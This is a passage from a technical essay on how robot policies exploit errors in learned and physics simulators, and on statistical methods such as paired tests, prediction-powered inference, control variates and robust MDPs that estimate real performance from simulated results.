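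Each simulated score comes from a different version of the learned game, so the table does not strictly prove a reversal within one simulator. But the controller trained at temperature 1.15 would have to score at least 2,086 out of 2,100 in the temperature 0.10 version for there to be no reversal in that version.

### Recent cases

Learned simulators have improved greatly since 2018, but policies still exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 16.5 hours of recordings from a humanoid robot. They then trained a policy inside the model to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one simulated run, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

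Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, which added 4.4 hours of data. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. This approach uses exploitation to find the model's errors, but each correction requires the real robot.

Policies also exploit crude physics models. The simulator in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, is reliable for moderate swimming strokes. A policy with no limits on its commands called for an oscillation faster than the motor could reproduce. The researchers never ran that policy on the fish, so the study doesn't show how the exploit would affect the real robot's performance. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that in early experiments with a four-legged robot, one simulated behaviour earned a high reward but the physical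 robot could not reproduce it.

The most detailed recent study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), examines a neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the network, trained policies inside it, and tested them in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. The study used no hardware, so the MuJoCo model stood in for the real robot.

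Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 test episodes, but in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside their own simulators. The training data explain much of this, because they consist of 200 seconds of walking without a fall and so gave the network no examples of falling to learn from. The failed policies also reached states and issued commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from those data as those of a policy that walks.

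A simulator can become more accurate and still produce policies that fail. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the originally released network on MuJoCo data. Every copy predicted more accurately both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of the 18 failed to walk. The accuracy tests used recorded commands, whereas a policy in training tries many others. All 18 copies came from one network, and Singh's registered tests of which accuracy measures predict walking were inconclusive, so the result may not hold for other simulators.

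Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, say that in practice policies mostly exploit a model's errors where it has little data. A common remedy is to penalise a policy for entering such regions, but this also stops it from finding good behaviour there. The penalty can also distort training. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated episode after a single step.

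Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose to repair the model by showing people pairs of simulated runs and asking which is more realistic. They ask about realism rather than success because someone judging success in a maze might prefer a run that passes through a wall. In tests with 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted moves in 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, those comparisons came from a program that knew the maze's rules, and people could not judge a slightly wrong friction coefficient as reliably.

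### When a reversal must exist

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a simulator can be wrong without reversing the order of any policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under transition model $T$. For a given task and set of policies, two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

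The paper proves that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset. A model is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Two models are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, including ties. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it, for instance all those whose action probabilities differ from its own by less than 0.01.

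The proof treats policies as points in a space and compares the directions in which simulated value and real value increase fastest from a given point. If these directions differ by an angle $\varphi$, there is another direction in which simulated value rises and real value falls, each at $\sin(\varphi/2)$ times its maximum rate. For an angle of 10°, that is about 9%. Two policies a small step apart in this direction form a reversed pair, because the one with the higher simulated value has the lower real value.

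A reversal is impossible only if the two directions agree wherever both landscapes slope, in which case the models rank all policies in the same order. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere.

This last step is the most important part of the theorem because it shows that a simulator's ranking errors extend beyond the bad policies that nobody would use. Non-equivalent models by definition rank some pair of policies differently, so the existence of a reversal is not very surprising. But they also reverse some pair among policies whose value is within any chosen distance of the best, and some pair among policies that are almost deterministic.

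### What the theorem leaves open

The reversal in the theorem can be small. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number $x$, with a real value of $-(x-1)^2$ and a simulated value of $-(x-1.1)^2$. Training that starts at $x=0$ raises the real value by 1 as $x$ increases to 1, then lowers it by 0.01 as $x$ continues to the simulator's optimum at 1.1. The simulator is therefore still very useful, even though training can exploit its error.

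The theorem also does not imply that training will find a reversed pair. Gradient ascent follows the gradient of the simulated value, and small steps improve the real value too, as long as the two gradients are less than 90° apart. Training is most likely to find a reversed pair late, when little real improvement is left but the simulated value can still rise. Stopping at the right moment would help, but in the example the simulated value rises smoothly through $x=1$ and gives no sign that the real value has started to fall.

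The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't directly cover a robot with continuous positions and speeds. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to many controllers either, because they have too few adjustable numbers to vary every action probability separately, so the set of policies they can represent contains no open subset. A reversal still follows wherever the two gradients with respect to those numbers point in different directions.

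When a team is only choosing between a few finished controllers, the simulator may rank them all correctly. The paper gives an example of three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition model, but it finds no general condition that guarantees this for a finite set of policies.

### The safe horizon

A more useful question is how large a reversal can be. The paper calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon of $h$ steps, Lobel and Parr's tight bound on the difference between the two models' values for one policy becomes

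$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

A reversal by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. That is impossible if $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

If the effective horizon is no longer than $H$, no pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models. For a tolerated reversal of 1, which is the reward for one perfect step, and a per-step error of 0.001,

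$$H(1,\,0.001)=1+\sqrt{1000}\approx 32.6$$

or about 33 steps. When $\varepsilon=1$, the formula simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so a simulator that is ten times as accurate extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps. A horizon of 1,000 steps would require a per-step error of about one in a million.

A simple example shows that the limit is tight. Suppose a robot has two gaits and earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls, after which it earns nothing. In the simulator, the first gait never causes a fall and the second causes one with probability $\delta$ per step. In reality, these probabilities are swapped. With $\delta=0.001$ and an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, the first gait is worth 1,000 in the simulator but 500 in reality, and the reverse is true of the second, so any competent training method would choose the gait that is worse in reality.

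Most pairs of models are far from this worst case. In two of the paper's exploitable examples, both with a horizon of 10 steps, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, compared with limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The pair with the larger per-step error had the smaller reversal. A horizon longer than $H$ therefore does not prove that there is a serious reversal. If the horizon is shorter than $H$, that is reassuring only if someone can justify the value of $\delta$.

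### Testing in the training simulator

A high score in the training simulator cannot show whether a policy has exploited that simulator, because the simulator's mistakes are part of the environment that produces the score. More runs can reveal that a controller's clean record was luck. But if a controller succeeds because a fireball vanishes when the controller moves, the fireball will vanish in the new runs too. For the robot with 10,000 clean runs, another 10,000 in the same simulator would not rule out that it relies on a simulator mistake.

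In Ha and Schmidhuber's results, the simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, and only the scores from the real game show that 1.15 is the best setting.

Engineers can sometimes recognise an exploit by watching the behaviour, even when the score is good, as when a box jumps into a robot's hand. Other exploits are too brief to see. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* describes a simulated can that sped up from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single physics step, between two video frames, without the robot touching it. The researchers therefore check every physics step and flag any object that starts to move faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. In their tests such errors spoiled good runs, but the same check could catch a policy that benefits from them. It could not detect that a simulated drawer lacks a catch, because a drawer that slides out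 smoothly breaks no physical law.

### Testing in a second simulator

A second simulator can reveal an exploit if its mistakes are different. Singh's failed policies looked nearly perfect in the neural network simulator but fell in MuJoCo, which calculates motion from physical equations and so can simulate a fall without recorded examples. A policy released by the network's original developers fell in only 1 of 80 MuJoCo episodes, which is evidence that MuJoCo was not simply too difficult. Without such a check, a failure in the second simulator shows only that at least one of the two simulators is wrong about that policy.

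How much a pass is worth depends on how far the two simulators share their errors. Return to the 1,000 policies with a real score of 70, and suppose that both simulators have errors with a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. The first simulator overrates the chosen policy by about 16 points, and the second overrates it by about $16\rho$ on average:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Score in the first simulator | Score in the second simulator | Real score |
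|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 78 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 83 | 70 |
| 1 | 86 | 86 | 70 |

If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the second score is right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score is only 3 points lower than the first, and a team could easily take this as confirmation even though both simulators are far too optimistic.

The errors of ordinary physics engines are probably highly correlated. Many engines treat objects as perfectly rigid, and *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* calls sudden ejections a known effect of the solvers that do so. Both simulators of the robot Cassie represented its feet with point contacts. The controller for the hydraulic hammer worked when moved between simulators but failed on the real machine. Two programs by different developers may also use the same measured friction values, simple motor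 model and list of things that could go wrong.

The second simulator also loses its value as a test if the team keeps using it. Each time engineers retrain a policy that failed there and keep the version that passes, they also select for the second simulator's mistakes. If they choose among the 1,000 policies by the average of both scores, that average overrates the winner by about 11 points, even when the two simulators' errors are unrelated. A simulator that serves as a test should therefore not be used for training or selection.

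Singh also made the reverse comparison, taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each learned simulator. Ranking 19 simulators by how well this policy followed its commands gave much the same order as ranking them by how well policies trained in them walked, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This closed-loop test matched that order better than ranking the simulators by their accuracy eight steps ahead did. But the test may partly measure how far each simulator had moved from the one in which the policy learned to walk, and it requires a trusted policy, which a team with a new robot may not have.

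You cannot determine $\rho$ by comparing simulators, because the error they share cancels when you subtract one simulated score from the other. Estimating $\rho$ requires results from the real robot for at least some of the same policies.

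## Measuring the error with matched real and simulated tests

The simplest way to measure a performance gap is to run real trials and compare their success rate with the simulated one. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) sent Spot, a four-legged robot, to look for objects such as a fridge or a backpack on one floor of a university building. Spot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45.5%), compared with 53.9% in an earlier simulated benchmark.

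It is hard to say how much of this 8.4-percentage-point gap comes from the simulator. The benchmark used six kinds of object in simulated homes, while the real trials used eleven kinds in offices and laboratories, and the team had also changed the robot's vision software. Chance also matters, because the 95% margin of error for 66 trials is about 12 points either way.

A *paired test* separates these causes. The team runs the same policy on matched cases, such as the same object in the same place on a real table and a simulated one. If the simulator is reasonably accurate, a difficult case lowers both scores. The difference between the scores then varies less from case to case than the real score does, so the team needs fewer real trials to measure it.

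### High correlations and wrong success rates

Most studies of simulators as test environments report a correlation between real and simulated success rates. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of SIMPLER, a 2024 project that adjusted a physics simulator's motion and images to match real robot scenes. SIMPLER's simulated rankings of robot policies matched the real ones.

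The usual measure, the Pearson correlation, shows how closely simulated and real scores follow a rising straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. It does not show whether the scores are equal. If a simulator gave every policy 50% plus half its real success rate, the correlation would be 1, but a policy that always failed in reality would score 50% in simulation.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest comparisons, with more than 1,600 real trials, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted Google's video model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. Eight policies then attempted five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both on the real robot and in the video model. Success rates in the video model ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones. The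 video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and each episode lasted only eight seconds.

To measure ranking errors, Choromanski and colleagues used the *mean maximum rank violation*. Each policy is compared with the policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and the largest real difference in success rate is recorded, or zero if there are none. The measure is the average of these values over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time in reality, and 50%, 55% and 20% in the simulator. The simulator swaps the top two, which are really 10 points apart, and ranks the third correctly, so the measure is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or about 7 points. The measure is zero whenever the simulator ranks every policy correctly, even if it scores them all 30 points too low.

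Other video models overrate policies. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, compared three policies on four real tasks and found a correlation of 0.95. But the line that best fits their results is

$$\text{simulated rate}=0.82\times\text{real rate}+10.5\%$$

so a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in reality would score about 19% in the model. One cause is that the model can turn a missed grasp into a successful lift. An earlier version, trained without extra examples of failure, would have given the same policy 26%. Its correlation was 0.93, so the correlation hardly registered the improvement.

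The errors can also be largest for the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) uses an ordinary simulator in place of reality. Across eight policies, one video model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's, but they were 12 to 18 points too low for the best three. The paper's own model ranked all eight correctly, and its scores were off by at most 7 points.

A correlation also depends on which policies the team compares. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is about 0.97. If the team compares only good policies, whose rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same simulator has a correlation of about 0.51. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models ranked the robot policy Octo above another policy, OpenVLA, although OpenVLA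 had done better on the real robot.

Many comparisons are also small. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 based on 20 real trials per policy. A success rate of 50% measured in 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses three policies and three tasks, with five real trials for each combination. With only three policies, two unrelated sets of scores have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

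*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real results, based on six policies that were each tested on the same 90 real sessions. The video model received the first image of each session and the policy's sequence of actions, then predicted the rest of the session. This was an open-loop test, because the policy never reacted to the model's images. It gives good evidence that the model predicts the results of given actions, but the match with real results could be worse in a closed-loop test if errors in the images led the policy to act differently.

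In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests on a much larger scale, with seven video models and eight tasks. People compared each complete simulated episode with the real one and scored the simulation from 0 to 3. A convincing video with the wrong outcome scored 1, and a distorted video with the right outcome scored 2. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model's usefulness for testing depends mainly on how faithfully it follows the robot's actions over a long run, and less on how realistic it looks from moment to moment.

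Even a large study measures the simulator's error only for the policies it tests. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a mistake in the simulator. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore proposes testing familiar policies and deliberately different ones, each in reality and in the model, and checking success rates as well as rankings.

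### Correcting a simulated average

Badithela and colleagues use paired tests to correct the simulated success rate itself. Their method, SureSim, applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique for combining many cheap predictions with a few careful measurements. Astronomers can use it, for instance, to count spiral galaxies with an image classifier and a small set of galaxies that people have labelled. In SureSim, the simulator makes the predictions and the real robot provides the measurements:

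1. Draw a large number of cases at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. A case might be an object and its position on the table.
2. Rebuild every case in the simulator and run the policy there.
3. Choose some of the cases at random and run the policy on them with the real robot as well.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences.
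5. Add this average to the simulated mean over all the cases.

Let $F$ be a simulated score and $Y$ a real one, both between 0 and 1. With $N$ simulated cases and $n$ pairs, the estimate of the real mean is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)$$

Suppose a policy has a mean score of 0.80 over 1,000 simulated cases. On 60 paired cases, its mean is 0.62 in reality and 0.78 in simulation. The average difference is −0.16, so the corrected estimate is $0.80-0.16=0.64$.

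The estimate is slightly higher than the real mean of 0.62 because the 60 cases seem to have been harder than usual. The simulated mean was 0.78 for these cases and 0.80 for the full set, so the real robot would probably have done a little better on the full set too.

The method works even with a bad simulator. On average, the first term equals the mean of $F$ and the second equals the mean of $Y$ minus the mean of $F$, so the simulator's bias cancels and the mean of $Y$ remains. The method therefore needs no assumed limit $\varepsilon$ on the difference between the real and simulated failure rates. But the bias cancels only if both sets of cases come from the same distribution, so the team must choose the real trials at random. If they pick the 60 easiest cases to set up, the correction applies only to easy cases.

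### How many real trials the simulator replaces

The corrected estimate is only useful if it is more precise than the plain average of the real trials. With very many simulated cases, its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)}{n}=\frac{\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_F^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across cases for a single policy. The video-model studies mostly report correlations across policies, which can be high even when $\rho$ is close to zero. For example, a simulator may correctly rank one policy above another but fail to predict which objects either of them will drop.

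The plain average of the real trials has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. If the two standard deviations are equal, the corrected variance is $2\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho)/n$, which is smaller only if

$$2(1-\rho)<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\rho>0.5$$

Below 0.5, the simulator adds more noise than it removes, and the team would do better to ignore it.

In the example, suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 0.35 and $\rho$ is 0.7. The 60 real trials alone give an estimate of 0.62 with a 95% margin of about 0.09, while the corrected estimate is 0.64 with a margin of about 0.07. Running a million simulated cases instead of 1,000 would leave the margin at about 0.07, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 pairs.

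*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) rearranges this type of formula to calculate how many measurements a study needs. With the same standard deviations and correlation, a margin of 0.05 requires about 113 pairs, compared with 188 real trials without a simulator. But the team has to guess the correlation in advance or estimate it with a small pilot study.

If the robot with 10,000 clean simulated runs scores 1 in every simulated case, the simulated mean is 1 and each difference is $Y_i-1$, so the corrected estimate is exactly the average of the real trials, and the 10,000 runs have no effect on it. A simulator in which nothing ever fails can't show which real cases are more likely to fail, so it can't make the estimate more precise. If the team then runs 60 real trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the real failure rate at 5%, the same as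 without a simulator.

### Tests with a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a Franka Panda robot arm with two cameras and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They used software to build a three-dimensional model of each object from a single photograph, then placed the models in a simulated copy of the workspace. They also took about 2,100 more objects from an online collection and used these only in simulation.

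The team tested two policies. One was a *diffusion policy*, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the tests measured how well it handled other objects. The other was $\pi_0$, a large pretrained policy that follows written instructions. The team had trained it further to put seven kinds of object into a box. Each real trial received a score of 0 for no grasp, 0.25 if the object slipped, 0.5 for a successful grasp, 0.75 if the robot then failed to release the object properly, or 1 for complete success.

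A single simulated run is a poor match for a single real one, because both policies can behave differently when an object moves by a few millimetres. The team therefore ran 20 simulations for each real starting position, with the object at slightly different places within a 2 cm square, and averaged the scores.

For each setting, they drew 60 pairs at random 100 times and compared the 90% confidence intervals with those from real trials alone:

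| Policy and starting positions | Correlation across cases | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulated objects reduced the average width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16, a modest gain given that the variance nearly halved. One reason is that SureSim doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve. Its intervals have to be valid for any distribution of scores within the permitted range, and the difference between two scores can be anywhere from −1 to 1, which is twice the range of the scores themselves.

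In the setting where the simulator didn't help, the real robot was nearly perfect, with an average score of 0.98, so there was little variation to predict. The simulator's failures also did not match the few real ones. This is discouraging for safety, because engineers most want extra evidence about systems that rarely fail.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to draw all the cases from one distribution. The additional objects came from a different collection, and with four starting positions $\pi_0$ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. If the additional objects were harder than those the robot would handle in use, the correction made the policy look worse than it is. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test needs a large stock of real objects with matching digital models, which does not yet exist.

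### Giving the simulator less weight

A simulator with a low correlation need not make the estimate worse if the team gives it less weight. The method of *control variates* multiplies the simulated scores by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\lambda F_i)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the SureSim correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight the variance becomes

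$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

which is never larger than that of the real trials alone. With very many simulated cases and equal standard deviations, the remaining variance, as a share of that from real trials alone, is:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Without weighting | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 51% |
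| 0.9 | 20% | 19% |

The best weight is unknown, so the team has to estimate it from the same few pairs. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of this for a weighted form of prediction-powered inference. When the scores follow a bell curve, weighting improves on the real trials alone only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or about 0.13 for 60 pairs. They also show that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

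Badithela and colleagues found the same problem in control variates. A 90% interval should contain the true mean in at least 90% of repeated experiments, a property called *coverage*. They checked this using artificial scores with a known mean. With 100 pairs and a large number of simulated cases, the control-variate intervals contained the true mean less often than they should have, while SureSim's intervals kept their coverage throughout. The control-variate intervals lost coverage in the settings where they were narrower than SureSim's and so looked better. An engineer with real data couldn't detect this loss of coverage because they don't know the true mean.

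A team can reduce the problem by using half the pairs to choose the weight and the other half to calculate the estimate, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. With 60 pairs, the correlation then has to be higher, about 0.19, for an improvement.

### Driving, walking and simulated customers

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, applied control variates to a driving system. Their simulator rebuilds a recorded drive from its sensor data, so every simulated scene has a real counterpart. For 138 drives through intersections, they compared the closest distance to another vehicle in reality and in simulation, and found a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 more simulated scenes made the average from the 138 real drives as precise as an average from 807 real drives alone.

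This high correlation is less surprising given that each simulated scene starts from a recording of the real one and the same driving policy controls both. A new policy might brake earlier or take another lane, and other drivers would react. The simulator would then have to generate reactions it has no recording of, so the old correlation might not hold.

Results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 commands to walk or turn at particular speeds and measured how closely it followed each one for two seconds. The correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the 200 pairs of real and simulated runs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but they could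 no longer use those 50 pairs in the estimate. Its variance was therefore only about 6% lower than that of an estimate from all 200 real runs. Since the simulated error alone was such a poor predictor, most of the improvement probably came from the commands.

A team could use the same approach for an AI customer service agent. Developers often test such agents on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play customers. In a paired test, a real person and a simulated user would bring the agent the same problem, such as getting a refund for a cancelled flight. If simulated users describe their problems more clearly than real people do, the agent will solve more problems for them, and this will show up in the average difference between the paired results.

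Pairing real and simulated conversations would be harder than pairing tests of a robot arm, because two people with the same problem may write very different messages. The team could run several simulated conversations for each real one and average the results, as Badithela and colleagues did by slightly varying object positions. The real customers would also have to be a random sample of the people who will use the agent. Volunteers paid to act out a problem may be more patient than someone whose flight has just been cancelled.

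### Measuring the error state by state

A corrected average shows how well a policy does overall, but an engineer who is designing a controller needs to know how wrong the model can be in each state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, propose a function $\gamma(s,a)$ that limits the error for each state $s$ and action $a$. In their setting, $f$ is a simple mathematical model that predicts the next state, and a detailed simulator with random noise plays the part of reality. If $\hat f$ is the simulator's next state, the function has to satisfy, for each state variable,

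$$\left|\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(s,a)\big]-f(s,a)\right|\le\gamma(s,a)$$

To find such a function, they choose a grid of test states so that every possible state is within a distance $r$ of one of them. At each test state, they run the simulator many times for every action and compare the average result with the model's prediction. They then fit a smooth curve that lies above all the measured differences and add a term $Lr$ to cover the states between the test points. They also add a small allowance for the error from averaging a finite number of runs.

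The term $Lr$ depends on a smoothness assumption. The constant $L$ limits how fast the model, the simulator's average and the fitted curve can change from one state to the next. If $L$ is 3 and no state is more than 0.01 from a test point, the error between test points can exceed the fitted curve by at most 0.03. Sangeerth and colleagues also assume they know a limit on the variance of the simulator's noise, which determines how many runs they need at each point.

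Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a robot rolling across a flat floor, but a poor one for contact. A drawer may slide freely until a catch stops it, and the error then jumps. Engineers can estimate $L$ from data, but if no test point lies close to the catch, the error will appear to change slowly everywhere.

Halving the distance $r$ also takes about 8 times as many test points for a robot with three state variables, and about 64 times as many for one with six. Testing this many points is feasible in a simulator, which can start in any state, but a real robot would have to return to each state repeatedly. The stated probability applies to each state and action separately, so a guarantee that covers all of them at once needs more runs.

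An earlier version of the method ignored the simulator's randomness, and a controller based on it steered a small wheeled robot into obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new version accounts for this randomness, but it still measures the difference between a model and a simulator, so the difference between the simulator and the real robot remains unknown.

### Choosing which real cases to test

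Real trials are expensive, so it makes sense to concentrate them where they will reveal the most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) presents a method for choosing each real trial based on the results so far, with a limit of 100 trials that vary the camera position, table height and object position. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating paired tests where the simulator's errors are large.

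If a team chooses difficult cases more often for matched real and simulated tests, a plain average of the differences will be biased toward those cases. The team can correct this by dividing each difference by the probability of choosing that case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases involve transparent objects, which the simulator handles badly. The team tests each of these with a probability of 0.3 and each of the other 900 with a probability of 1/30, which gives about 30 pairs of each kind. Each pair with a transparent object then represents about 3.3 cases, and each other pair represents 30. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, and testing transparent objects more often makes it more precise if their differences vary much more than the others.

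Researchers can use a simulator to find cases for real trials. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into the first image of a simulated scene and looked for dangerous behaviour. In one scene, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard. They repeated the scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. The simulator's success rates need not be accurate for this, since the real trial shows whether the danger exists. But a search that finds nothing provides little evidence about dangers that the simulator cannot represent.

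Sometimes the real system changes after engineers calibrate the simulator. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that orders stock according to a model of demand. If the shop always orders ten units and sells them all, its records never show whether it could have sold twenty. Even if demand had doubled, recalibrating the model with these records would not reveal it, because the shop never orders more than ten units.

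Parikh and colleagues compare four responses: keep the old simulator, recalibrate it from ordinary operation, try other actions everywhere, or run a limited experiment on a random sample of shops. They prove that when a change affects only actions the policy never takes, neither of the first two responses detects it, and the accumulated loss grows with the square of time. Detecting such a change requires trying an action that currently looks worse, which adds some loss if nothing has changed.

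Results from a simulated fleet of vending machines were consistent with this. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the old simulator's policy by more than a few per cent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines, recalibrating from ordinary records worked best. When demand had shifted at many machines, limited experiments worked best in most cases.

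However, the limit on an experiment's loss may fail, because the operator has to calculate the expected loss with the current simulator, which may be wrong about exactly the actions under test. Parikh and colleagues prove that the limit holds for the real loss if the system has not changed. If it has, the real loss could exceed the limit, which matters a great deal if the untried action is a robot moving faster near people.

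### One policy, one set of conditions, one average

A paired test measures the error only for the policy tested. Retraining changes which states the policy visits, and it may teach the policy to exploit a mistake in the simulator that the old policy never encountered. In the example, the difference of −0.16 was measured on the old policy, so using it to correct the new policy's simulated score would be a guess. Each new version needs its own pairs, so a team that retrains every week and wants 60 pairs each time needs more than 3,000 real trials a year.

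Choosing between two policies takes further work. *Beyond Binary Success: Sample-Efficient and Statistically Rigorous Robot Policy Comparison* (2026) notes that existing methods for combining real and simulated tests do not address how to compare policies. If two corrected scores are 0.64 and 0.68, each with a margin of error of 0.07, the data do not show which policy is better.

The correction also applies only to the distribution the cases came from. If the robot moves from a kitchen to a workshop, the team can reweight the old pairs for objects that appear in both places, but it has no pairs for drills and soldering irons. Luo and colleagues add that real driving data often overrepresent unusual or dangerous situations because engineers collect them on purpose. An average over such data describes ordinary driving only after reweighting.

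The average doesn't show how a policy fails. A score of 0.64 could come from a robot that has some trouble with every object, or from one that handles most objects perfectly but always drops glasses. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which uses another simulator in place of reality, tested whether video models reproduce different kinds of failure. The model with the highest correlation for success rates, 0.60, had a correlation of 0.46 for planning failures and 0.35 for execution failures.

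Rare failures are the hardest to measure this way. If a robot injures someone in one run out of 1,000, there is a 94% chance that no injury will occur in 60 real trials. If the simulator doesn't produce the injury either, every pair will agree and the correction will be zero.

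## Assuming a limit on the error

When a team cannot run enough real trials to measure a simulator's error, it can assume a limit on the error and work out how badly a policy could do within that limit. The limit defines an *uncertainty set*, a collection of environment models that the team assumes contains the real environment. The set might contain every version of a simulator with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6. A policy's worst-case value is its value in the model in the set where it does worst. If the set contains the real environment, the policy's real value can't be lower than this worst-case value.

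### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is an environment with rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces its single transition model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{T\in\mathcal P}\ J_T(\pi)$$

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the designer picks a policy, and then an imaginary adversary picks the model where that policy does worst.

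The game is easiest to solve when each state and action has its own set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions for the next state. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the best worst-case value then satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal policies:

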